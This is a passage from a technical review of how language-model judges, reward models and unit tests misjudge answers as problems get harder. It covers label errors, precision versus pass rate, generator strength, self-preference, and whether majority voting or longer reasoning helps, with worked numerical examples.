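Overly strict labels lower measured precision, and mistakes the labels share with the verifier raise it. Measured precision is unbiased if the labels are right about every answer the verifier accepts, even if they are wrong about many it rejects. The two kinds of error could also cancel out, but nobody could know this without checking the labels.

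Wrong labels can even make a verifier appear to get worse as problems get harder when its actual error rates stay the same. In the next table, the verifier's actual recall is 90% and its actual false positive rate is 0.1% at every difficulty level. The labels mark 1% of wrong answers as correct at every level, independently of the verifier's errors.

| Pass rate | Share of answers labeled correct that are correct | Measured recall |
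|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 89% |
| 10% | 92% | 83% |
| 1% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 8% |

Only the pass rate has changed in these results, but a researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the verifier fails to recognize correct answers to hard problems.

### Better labels and their costs

Extending the tests is the cheapest way to improve correctness labels for programs. HardTests cost an average of $0.23 per problem in GPT-4o fees. At the hardest level, they accepted about a tenth as many of Qwen's wrong programs as CodeContests' tests did. They also seem better for training. Reinforcement learning with HardTests raised Qwen3-4B's chance of solving a problem within ten attempts from 56% to 65%, while TACO's tests raised it only to 57%.

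However, the method needs solutions known to be correct, which a new problem may not have. Even with the better tests, 44% of the accepted Qwen programs at the hardest level were wrong, and precision on human-written programs was only two points higher than with TACO's tests. Language models may be bad at finding the most subtle errors. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), every model tested struggled to write tests that exposed harder faults, and human experts did much better.

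Formal proof gives far more reliable labels, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem. The main cost is producing the proof. Epoch AI (2026) allows each model one attempt at each problem in *FrontierMath Erdős*, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. That budget covers solving the problem as well as formalizing the proof, so formalizing a known solution could cost less. But failing to produce a formal proof doesn't show that an informal solution is wrong, so researchers who need labels for both correct and wrong solutions can't rely on formal proof alone.

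Another option is to have several experts label each answer. If two experts each wrongly pass 1% of wrong answers, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve an answer would reduce the 99 mislabeled answers in the example to about one. But if each also rejects 10% of correct answers, the pair would reject 19 of the 100 correct ones. Experts can also make the same mistakes, as the three reviewers for each SWE-Bench Verified problem apparently did.

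Annotators also agree less often on harder problems. The first three ProcessBench annotators agreed on 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

Experts may also disagree about what counts as correct. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes a test of AI systems on ten hard math problems, with two or three referees for each. The referees could call an answer essentially flawless, publishable after minor revisions, publishable after major revisions, or unacceptable. To use these grades as labels for a verifier, a researcher would have to decide which of the middle grades count as correct.

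Experts can measure a verifier's precision by checking only the answers it accepts. The strict verifier in the example accepts about 100 of the 10,000 answers. At 90 minutes each, the average grading time for Hard2Verify, checking them would take about 150 hours instead of 15,000. To measure recall, the experts would also have to find the correct answers among the thousands it rejected.

Checking only the answers on which the verifier and the labels disagree can miss the most misleading errors, though it would take even less work. If the verifier accepts all 99 of the wrong answers that are labelled correct, none of them will be checked, and its measured precision will stay at about 95% when the true figure is 45%.

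## Which verifier errors grow as problems get harder?

As problems get harder, verifiers reject more of the correct answers. The evidence is less clear on whether they also accept more of the wrong ones. How often they accept wrong answers seems to depend more on which model wrote the answer than on how hard the problem is. Precision falls on hard problems even if neither error grows, so low precision alone doesn't show that a verifier has become less accurate.

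### A test of 15 judges

The most direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues. They collected 2,347 math problems from eight benchmarks, ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad problems, 1,196 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. The last group includes short logic problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of their 15 models, using a total of 960 answers per problem.

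The same 15 models then each judged eight answers per problem from every generator, four correct and four wrong where possible. If a generator had fewer than four correct answers, Zhou and colleagues used all of them and added wrong ones to make eight. They determined correctness by comparing final answers with the answer key. For math, language models rechecked answers that the comparison program failed to match, because it sometimes misses correct answers in unusual formats.

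A real generator would produce far fewer correct answers to hard problems than this, but that doesn't distort the true positive and true negative rates, because Zhou and colleagues measured them separately.

They sorted the problems in each domain into four equal groups by difficulty and calculated both rates for each group. They also compared generators of different strengths. The table shows the direction of their findings.

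| Change | Share of correct answers rejected | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems, ordinary judges | Rises | No consistent trend |
| Harder problems, two reasoning models as judges | Rises | Rises |
| Stronger generators, ordinary judges | Falls slightly | Rises a lot |

The pattern in the first row held for all the model families and in all three domains. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the rates for each problem separately, the true positive rate also varied more among harder problems. Some of this extra variation probably comes from small numbers of correct answers. If a problem has only three, a judge's true positive rate on it can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

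### How well the result holds up

Zhou and colleagues tried two other prompts with one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, on the math problems. One told the judge to solve the problem before looking for mistakes, and the other told it to grade the solution step by step like a math teacher. The true positive rate still fell on harder problems with both prompts. It also fell for a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, which they tested only on math.

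They also replaced their measure of difficulty with one that doesn't need an answer key. They took eight answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured how much the answers disagreed. If a share p₁ of the answers give one result, p₂ give another, and so on, the score is

difficulty = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log 8.

The score is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they are all different. If four answers are the same, two share a different result and the last two are each unique, the score is 0.58. The main findings stayed the same. The score is useful in practice because the true pass rate on a new problem is unknown, but a hard problem would look easy if the model always made the same mistake on it.

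The biggest exception came from reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in the mode where the models reason at length before answering. Like the other judges, both models rejected more correct answers when problems were hard, but they also accepted more wrong answers in all three domains. Both errors are therefore a concern with reasoning models, which developers increasingly use as judges.

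These reasoning models and Qwen3-235B date from 2025, so the checks provide little evidence about the stronger models released since. GPT-5's good results on Hard2Verify don't show whether its errors grow with difficulty, because that benchmark has no easy problems for comparison.

### A better solver is not always a better judge

Zhou and colleagues also found that judges that are better at solving problems make fewer errors overall, but the advantage depends on difficulty. On math problems with an average pass rate between 10% and 30%, balanced accuracy leveled off at around 65%, even for the judges that were best at solving them.

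On math problems with an average pass rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but as judges both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. Being a better solver did help on easier problems, with an average pass rate of 40–50%. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these and reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with about 70% for a model that solved half of them.

On the hard language reasoning questions, the judges' balanced accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than chance. This can happen on multiple-choice questions if a judge reaches a wrong answer itself and then rejects every answer that differs from it.

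Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can differ in how useful they are on a hard problem. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 65%, and so does a judge that accepts 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If only 10% of all answers are correct, then 15% of the answers the first judge accepts are correct, compared with 31% for the second.

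### Strong generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured the true negative rate only on problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once. For each problem, they randomly chose one wrong answer per generator. They repeated this eight times and averaged the results. They measured the true positive rate the same way, using correct answers.

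In math, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B. False positive rates followed a similar pattern for nearly all judges in all three domains. Judges had much less trouble with correct answers. Most accepted over 70% of them from nearly every generator, and close to 100% from the strongest ones.

When a judge has a false positive rate of 83%, its acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer by Qwen3-32B, its acceptance would multiply the odds of correctness by only 1.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance could multiply the odds by up to 3.1.

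Wrong answer keys could exaggerate this difference, because a strong generator is more likely to find the true answer and have it counted as a mistake. But they can't plausibly explain all of it. Even if the judge accepted every such answer, about three-quarters of the problems would need a wrong key to raise the false positive rate from 32% to 83%.

A strong generator can still be the better choice for a hard problem because it gives more correct answers. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B has a 5% pass rate on a problem and Qwen3-32B has 30%. If the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepts 90% of Llama's correct answers and all of Qwen3-32B's, its precision is 13% for Llama and 34% for Qwen3-32B. The precision is higher for Qwen3-32B mostly because more of its answers were correct before the judge filtered them.

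### The mix of generators changes with difficulty

The effects of difficulty and generator strength are hard to separate because Zhou and colleagues pooled the answers of all 15 generators when they compared difficulty groups. Strong generators rarely fail on easy problems, so most wrong answers to those problems come from weak generators. All the generators fail often on hard problems, so a larger share of the wrong answers comes from strong ones.

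This can make a judge look worse on hard problems even if difficulty has no effect on it. Suppose that, at every difficulty, a judge rejects 70% of a weak generator's wrong answers and 20% of a strong generator's.

| | Wrong answers by the weak generator | Wrong answers by the strong generator | Total rejected | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 400 | 100 | 300 | 60% |
| Hard problems | 400 | 400 | 360 | 45% |

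The judge treats each generator's answers the same way on easy and hard problems, but its measured true negative rate falls by 15 points.

The ordinary judges' measured true negative rate had no consistent trend despite this effect, so they may have been slightly better at rejecting any one generator's wrong answers on hard problems. The changing mix of generators could explain some of the decline in the two reasoning models' rate, but it probably doesn't explain why they differed from the ordinary judges, who faced a similar mix.

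Unfinished checks might explain part of that difference. When a judge ran out of space before giving a verdict, Zhou and colleagues counted the check as half an acceptance and half a rejection. If reasoning models run out of space more often on hard problems, their true positive and true negative rates would both move toward 50%. For example, a judge with a true negative rate of 90% on the checks it finishes would score 82% if it failed to finish one check in five.

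The changing mix of generators can't explain why judges reject more correct answers to hard problems. Most correct answers to those problems come from strong generators, whose correct answers judges accept slightly more often. The mix should have raised the true positive rate on hard problems, so the decline for a given generator could be larger than the measured one.

In a more direct check, Zhou and colleagues took one weak, one medium and one strong generator, and measured difficulty by each generator's own pass rate. The judges were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. Both had lower true positive rates on harder problems, for every generator and in all three domains.

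### Few correct answers, and some of them lucky

The hardest problems contribute little to any measurement of the true positive rate, because it is measured only on correct answers and generators produce few of those. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a generator that solved a problem 20 times out of 64 contributes four correct answers, one that solved it once contributes one, and one that never solved it contributes none. The true positive rate for the hardest group therefore mostly reflects the easier problems in that group. These results can't establish how judges would perform on problems with a 1% pass rate, where 64 samples often include no correct answer.

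On harder problems, more of the correct answers may also be lucky. Zhou and colleagues labeled answers by their final result, so a judge that rejected a correct answer because of its bad reasoning would be marked wrong. This is especially likely on the multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess correctly.

Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning could alone produce a large drop in a judge's measured true positive rate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound solutions and 50% of flawed solutions with correct answers, whatever the difficulty. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers are flawed on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. At those rates, the judge's measured true positive rate would fall from 89% on GSM8K to 69% on Omni-MATH.

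ProcessBench also suggests that the decline is at least partly real. None of its flawless solutions are lucky guesses, yet GPT-4o accepted far fewer of them on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, and o1-mini accepted slightly fewer. Solutions to the harder problems are longer, which may explain some of the drop, but their length is also part of why hard problems are difficult to check.

### Comparing whole tasks

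*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares tasks instead of individual problems. It covers 37 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and nine datasets. Six datasets contain existing questions on math, science, social science and common sense. The other three contain 1,000 generated puzzles each:

- Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells.
- 3SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.
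- Multiplications of two 4 × 4 matrices.

In the comparison of tasks, the 21 post-trained models verified their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. In all three cases, verifiers were more accurate on tasks that were easier for the generators to solve.

The study measured plain accuracy, which depends on the share of answers that are correct, so this result may not mean that verifiers get worse on harder tasks. Most judges are better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones, so they score higher when more of the answers are correct. The table shows the size of this effect for a judge whose acceptance rates stay fixed at the averages Iyengar found on MATH-500, 93.1% for correct answers and 50.7% for wrong ones.

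| Generator's accuracy on the task | Judge's plain accuracy | Judge's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 71% |
| 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 10% | 54% | 71% |

At least part of the correlation in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* could therefore come from how accuracy is calculated, so the correlation isn't good evidence that either error rate grows with difficulty.

The study also found that verifier accuracy was high relative to how often the generators solved the problems on four datasets: Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and a collection of problems from AIME, an American high school math competition. GSM8K is easy and AIME is much harder, so the type of task matters as well as its difficulty. The other five datasets were matrix multiplication and four that depend heavily on knowledge. A judge checking a factual answer needs much the same knowledge as the model that wrote it.

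*When Does Verification Pay Off?* points out that solving Sudoku and 3SAT takes exponential time, but checking a solution takes only polynomial time. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits and confirming that the original digits haven't changed. The obvious way to check a matrix product is to redo the calculation.

The puzzles in the study are too small to show whether verifiers would remain accurate on much larger puzzles that are hard to solve. Its 3SAT problems have at most eight variables, so there are no more than 256 possible solutions to try. They also have at most eight conditions, and a random guess will satisfy each one about seven times out of eight. The results do suggest that some answers are easy to check.

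### Judges may simply accept less on hard problems

Studying only one generator also avoids the changing mix of generators. Iyengar used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which answered each of 646 GPQA questions 100 times, and had eight language models judge the answers. For each question, Iyengar calculated how often the judges accepted correct answers (the true positive rate) and wrong answers (the false positive rate). The rank correlation with "task difficulty" was 0.54 for the true positive rate and 0.65 for the false positive rate.

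Iyengar doesn't state whether higher values on this scale mean harder or easier questions. They probably mean easier ones, because the paper elsewhere represents difficulty by the share of attempts that succeed, and because it describes "the same coupling" in a software patch verifier that is more lenient on easy issues. If so, the judges accept fewer correct answers to hard questions, as in Zhou and colleagues' test, but also fewer wrong ones.

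If the scale runs the other way, the judges accept a larger share of both correct and wrong answers on hard questions. Either way, the two acceptance rates move together, as they would if the judges became stricter or more lenient without getting worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The correlations don't show whether that ability also changes, because the answer depends on how far each rate moves.

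Accounting for these differences between problems can make predictions more accurate. Iyengar used a few attempts per software issue to predict how often a coding agent would succeed with more attempts and a patch verifier. The predictions were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points with a model that let the verifier's error rates vary between issues, and by 5.4 points with a model that used the same true positive rate for every issue and didn't link the verifier's errors to difficulty.

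Reward models may have a more basic problem, because most of those Bae examined could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on hard problems. Bae used Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MATH-500 and GPQA problems that the model solved less than 30% of the time. If the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap almost completely, no threshold can separate them. The GPQA result needs some caution because the questions have four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A reward model can't be expected to recognize a lucky guess if the reasoning behind it is no better than that behind a wrong answer.

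### Two causes of falling precision

Precision can fall because the pass rate falls or because the verifier's error rates change. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones on an easy problem with a 50% pass rate. The table shows the size of each effect by comparing this case with a hard problem that has a 5% pass rate.

| Problem | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Average samples per correct answer accepted |
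|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2 |
| Hard, same error rates | 90% | 10% | 32% | 22 |
| Hard, more correct answers rejected | 60% | 10% | 24% | 33 |
| Hard, both errors grow | 60% | 20% | 14% | 33 |
| Hard, fewer answers of both kinds accepted | 60% | 5% | 39% | 33 |

The lower pass rate alone reduces precision by 58 points, and the drop in the true positive rate then reduces it by another 8. This split depends on the order of the changes. If the true positive rate fell first, precision would drop by only 4 points, and the lower pass rate would then reduce it by 62.

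Using odds avoids this problem because the effects multiply. On the easy problem, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are 9 to 1. The lower pass rate divides these odds by 19, the lower true positive rate divides them by 1.5, and the doubled false positive rate divides them by 2. So in this example, the lower pass rate reduces the odds far more than either change in the verifier.

In the last row, precision is higher than with unchanged error rates because the verifier rejects more wrong answers, which raises precision more than rejecting more correct answers lowers it. However, the generator needs 33 samples instead of 22 for each correct answer accepted. The same effect on precision may have occurred with the judges on GPQA, if the probable reading of the scale is right.

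Bae simulated both kinds of error on four sets of math and programming problems with average pass rates between 1% and 9%. The study tested a system that had an average of 16 attempts per problem and used another model's past results to choose which unsolved problem to try next. With a perfect verifier, this system solved more problems than one that tried the problems in order.

A verifier that rejected 20% of correct answers barely reduced this advantage, and in some cases increased it. A verifier that accepted 2% of wrong answers reduced it by about 40%, and one that accepted 5% almost eliminated it. The system stopped working on a problem as soon as the verifier accepted an answer, and at 5% the verifier had accepted a wrong answer to most of the problems that the model could not solve.

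## Why do verifiers fail on hard problems, and does more checking help?

Judges often check an answer by solving the problem themselves, so they reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. They also tend to accept wrong answers that have no obvious errors or that resemble their own. Repeating a check removes random mistakes, but not mistakes that a judge makes every time or that several judges share.

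### Judges compare answers with their own solutions

Zhou and colleagues read judges' explanations and found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the candidate's. On harder problems, the judge's answer was wrong more often, which led it to reject correct candidates. They then gave another language model the correct answers and had it check the explanations behind wrongful rejections for mistakes in the judge's own solution. It found such mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

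The judges' own mistakes therefore explain many of these rejections, but probably not most. In other cases, the judge may have objected to flawed reasoning behind a correct final answer. Even within the 39.1%, the judge may sometimes have made a mistake in its explanation but rejected the answer for a different reason.

A simple model shows what to expect from a judge that does nothing except compare final answers. Suppose the judge solves the problem without looking at the candidate, and accepts the candidate if the two answers match. It gets the right answer with probability q. When it is wrong, its answer matches a given wrong candidate with probability m. Then

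true positive rate = q,

false positive rate = (1 − q)m.

| Judge solves the problem (q) | Wrong answers match (m) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 2% | 89% |
| 40% | 10% | 40% | 6% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 51% |
| 10% | 33% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

In the first three rows, harder problems greatly reduce the true positive rate but barely change the false positive rate, which resembles Zhou and colleagues' main finding for ordinary judges. The last row represents a question with four options, where the judge and the generator choose evenly among the three wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is then worse than chance, as it was for Zhou and colleagues' judges on hard language reasoning questions.

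In this model, acceptance is evidence that an answer is correct only if q > (1 − q)m, meaning that the judge reaches the correct answer more often than it reaches the particular wrong answer it is checking.

Real judges also read the candidate's reasoning, which can mislead them. The eight judges in Iyengar's data accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers to MATH-500. If they had only compared those answers with their own, they would have had to get at least half of those problems wrong, often by making the same mistake as the generator. It's more likely that they accepted many of the wrong answers because the reasoning looked convincing.

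### How much the judge's own skill matters

On medium problems in Zhou and colleagues' test, a judge's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its ability to solve problems. On hard problems, it leveled off at about 65% in math and barely rose in the other two domains. On easy problems, with average pass rates of 80–90%, balanced accuracy rose steadily until the judge could solve about 90% of them, and much faster after that.

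The plateau on hard math problems is surprising because a good solver should be able to do better by comparing final answers. On problems with pass rates of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% but had a balanced accuracy of only about 70% as a judge. In the simple model, a judge that solves 60% of problems (q = 60%) has a balanced accuracy above 70% unless more than half of its wrong answers match the candidate's. So Qwen3-32B might have judged these problems better if it had ignored the candidate's reasoning and compared only final answers. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem first, but they tested it on Qwen2.5-72B, which solved only about 40% of these problems.

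They also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for math answers. GPT-4o had little advantage on the easiest and hardest problems, where filtering with either judge raised accuracy by at most about ten percentage points. Even the small judge accepted most correct answers on easy problems, so a better judge could add little, and neither judge was accurate enough to help much on hard ones.

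Solving ability may still help a judge on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues' judges were mostly ordinary models from 2024 and 2025. Pandit and colleagues included stronger judges in their Hard2Verify test, where GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 90% on whole solutions and Llama-3.3-70B had 57%. The ranking of the judges roughly matched their ability to solve hard math problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need some minimum level of that ability. The plateau may therefore apply only to judges below that level.

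The weak judges in the two studies also failed in opposite ways. Zhou and colleagues' judges rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, while the weak judges on Hard2Verify accepted nearly everything. The type of problem is a likely reason. Most Hard2Verify solutions are proofs or other open-ended work, so a judge can't compare its own final answer with the candidate's. If it also can't find a flaw in the argument, it will probably accept the solution.

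### Strong generators make consistent mistakes

A problem might ask how many real solutions the equation x² = 4x has. One solver divides both sides by x, gets x = 4 and concludes that there is one solution. The steps are consistent with each other, and substituting 4 into the equation seems to confirm the answer. To reject it, a judge must notice that dividing by x excluded x = 0. Another solver finds both x = 0 and x = 4 but then says that there is one solution. A judge can reject this answer without doing any algebra because it contradicts the solver's own work.

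According to Zhou and colleagues, strong generators more often make the first kind of mistake and weak generators the second. They say this is why Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong math answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. To test this, they had a language model search wrong solutions for self-contradictions and basic math errors, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

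This evidence is partly circular, because the model that searched for errors is also a kind of verifier. If strong generators' errors are harder for language models to detect, that model would have found fewer of them even if they were as common as weaker generators' errors.

Another possible explanation is that verifiers are more lenient toward everything a strong generator writes. Iyengar tested this with 19 reward models on MATH-500. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers would pass, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce.

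The reward models had apparently given higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, correct and wrong. They were no worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. The test covers only one pair of generators, both from the same family, and it counts how many reward models changed direction without measuring the size of each change.

Leniency could also explain much of the result for judges. Suppose a judge gives each answer a hidden score and accepts those above a fixed threshold. The scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, and the judge accepts 90% of the weak generator's correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones. If the strong generator's answers all score higher by the same amount, so that 83% of its wrong answers pass, then 99.7% of its correct ones will pass. Zhou and colleagues found that judges do accept close to 100% of the strongest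 generators' correct answers, so their results can't distinguish leniency from subtler mistakes.

Unit tests and judges that give only a verdict have no threshold to adjust. The false positive rate of HumanEval's tests rises with the generator's strength, and Iyengar found the same on MBPP. A program's style can't influence a test, so leniency can't be the cause. Wrong programs from stronger models probably fail on fewer inputs, so a small set of tests is more likely to miss the errors.

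### Why a strong generator's accepted answers can still be better

Verifiers accept a larger share of a strong generator's wrong answers than of a weak one's, yet the answers they accept from the strong generator are often more likely to be correct, because it gives fewer wrong answers. This holds only if the strong generator is a sufficiently better solver. Qwen2.5-72B accepts 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Suppose again that it accepts 90% of Llama's correct answers and all of Qwen3-32B's. If Llama solves a problem 5% of the time, Qwen3-32B has to solve it about 11% of the time for its accepted answers to be correct as often as Llama's. If Qwen3-32B solves it 8% of the time, it is still the better solver, but only 9% of its accepted answers are correct, compared with 13% of Llama's.

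Zhou and colleagues found that filtering answers with a verifier usually shrinks a strong generator's lead over a weak one without eliminating it. When GPT-4o filtered answers to 181 math problems with average pass rates of 70–80%, Gemma-2-27B's accuracy lead over Gemma-2-9B fell from 10.3 points to 2.5 points among the accepted answers. Over all the problems in a domain, filtering typically closed 30–50% of the gap between the weak and strong generators.

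A cheap generator with a good verifier can sometimes replace an expensive one, but the evidence for this is weaker on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found that filtering answers with a verifier helped weak and medium generators most on problems with average pass rates of 30% or more. On harder problems, a weak generator may produce no correct answers.

### Judges favor answers like their own

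*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares how models judge answers from themselves, from other models in the same family, and from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked another family's.

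The study also measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were, by converting each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. Among 12 models, a judge accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were more like its own, both within and across model families.

One reason may be that similar models are more likely to reach the same wrong answer, which raises m in the simple model of a judge that compares final answers. If the judge solves 40% of problems, raising m from 10% to 50% increases its false positive rate from 6% to 30%.

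Another possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they write it. In the study, phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If a model corrects every mistake it can detect, a second check by the same model will probably miss the ones that remain. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers after training in reasoning, but became more useful as judges of other model families' answers.

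However, generator strength explains part of the difference between checking oneself and checking others. When a strong model judges its own answers, the generator is strong, while its average for other families includes weaker generators, whose mistakes are easier to catch. Accurate generators also have less room to improve. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a verifier gain of 25 points when the generator is right 50% of the time, but only 6 points when it is right 90% of the time.

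Comparing several judges on the same generators partly avoids this problem. JudgeBench allows this comparison, and its results suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was especially poor at detecting its own mistakes.

Hard2Verify gives mixed evidence on whether models judge their own solutions more leniently. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught the smallest share of errors in its own work. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions rather than its own, so Gemini's errors may be hard to find. Using a judge from another family is still a sensible precaution, but these studies don't show how much it would help with a generator of the same strength.

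### Is checking easier than solving?

In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each label the steps of its own solutions as correct or incorrect. On nearly all problems, the share of steps that the model labeled correctly was higher than the share that were correct. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

The comparison sets a very low bar. If 60% of the steps in a model's solutions are correct, the model can match that score as a verifier by marking every step as correct. It scores higher if the wrong steps it catches outnumber the correct steps it rejects. GPT-4.1 accepted 86% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify but still judged about 63% of all steps correctly. Only 58% of the steps were correct, so by this measure even GPT-4.1 checked the solutions better than the other models wrote them.

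*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, reports the opposite result. Across several benchmarks and model families, models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions.

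Both results could be true because the comparison depends on how hard the tasks are. If half of the answers are correct, a judge that guesses will be right 50% of the time. A model that solves 10% of a set of hard problems will look better at checking than at solving even if it only guesses. If it solves 95% of a set of easy problems, it will look worse at checking unless it judges at least 95% of the answers correctly.

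Neither comparison shows whether a verifier is accurate enough to use when correct answers are rare. The workshop paper does suggest giving the judge explicit criteria, which made the models more accurate at checking.

### When a majority vote lowers precision

A common way to get more out of a judge is to ask several times and take a majority vote. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false positive rates for a single judgment, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority vote of k judgments, where k is odd. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the precision ceiling if

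Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

Precision falls whenever t/f falls, so voting does harm if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers (f) by a larger factor than that of correct answers (t).

Voting reinforces the more likely verdict on each answer. A majority vote over many judgments will almost always accept a wrong answer that has a 75% chance of passing a single judgment, and almost always reject one that has a 5% chance.

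Iyengar gives two examples, each with a pass rate of 40%. In both, 60% of the wrong answers pass a single judgment 75% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. The examples differ only in how the judge treats correct answers.

| Correct answers | True positive rate, one judgment | True positive rate, many | False positive rate, one judgment | False positive rate, many | Ceiling, one judgment | Ceiling, many |
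|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always pass, 10% never do | 90% | 90% | 47% | 60% | 56% | 50% |
| Each passes 60% of the time | 60% | 100% | 47% | 60% | 46% | 53% |

In the first example, voting can't help the correct answers because the judge always gives the same verdict on them. In the second, voting corrects all the wrongful rejections, which more than makes up for the wrongful acceptances it adds.

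Iyengar tested this on the eight judges from the MATH-500 and GPQA data, choosing one at random for each judgment.

| Change from one judgment to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Multiplied by 1.05 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Multiplied by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.07 |
| Precision ceiling on individual problems | Fell on 61% of them | Rose on 86% of them |
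| Average precision ceiling | Stayed at 72% | Rose from 57% to 64% |
| Success with 4, 16 and 64 samples | Changed by −0.3 to +0.1 points | Rose by 1.2, 3.3 and 4.8 points |

Voting didn't help on MATH-500 because the judges shared many mistakes. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer, so a majority vote would nearly always accept it too. On GPQA, a majority accepted wrong answers less often. GPQA questions are hard, so difficulty alone doesn't make voting useless. Its usefulness depends on whether most judges accept the same wrong answers.

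The gain on GPQA is small compared with the effect of a low pass rate. Nine judgments multiplied the odds that an accepted answer is correct by about 1.4 (1.07/0.75). If a single judgment doubles the odds on a problem with a 1% pass rate, precision is 2.0%. Nine judgments would raise it to only 2.8% if they helped as much as on GPQA.

Average error rates can also make voting look better than it is, because judges' error rates vary with the difficulty of the question. Using the same judge error rates for every question, Iyengar predicted a GPQA gain of 10 points for 64 samples, about twice the real gain. Predictions based on the judges' actual behavior on a separate set of questions came within 0.2 points.

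Extra judgments also use computation that could produce more answers. Iyengar compared ways to divide a fixed amount of computation between the two, with each judgment using as much as a new answer. On GPQA, always using nine judgments gave a success rate 3.8 points below that of the best division, and always using one gave a rate 2.6 points below. On MATH-500, the rate was 1.7 points below the best with nine judgments and within 0.1 points of it with one.

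Combining verifiers into a single score can work better than voting on some problems but worse than a single judgment on others. Iyengar also tested Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, by submitting the answer it scored highest. This got 86–93% of MATH-500 problems right, compared with about 81% when judges voted. On GPQA it got about 43%, worse than accepting answers on a single judgment (46–49%). Developers therefore need to test each way of combining verifiers on the kind of problem they care about.

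### Longer reasoning and finer scores

Reasoning for longer helped more than voting in Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, up to 16 times at its lowest reasoning setting and took a majority vote on each step, but this did no better than a single run. A single run at the highest setting raised the score for labeling every step from 59.7 to 70.9. The larger gpt-oss-120B improved from 61.5 to 74.6.

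Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier has to work through the steps of a solution in order, so several short checks can't replace one long check. This also fits Iyengar's condition. If a judge usually accepts a certain false step after a short check, voting over many short checks will accept it more consistently, while longer reasoning gives the judge a chance to find the error.

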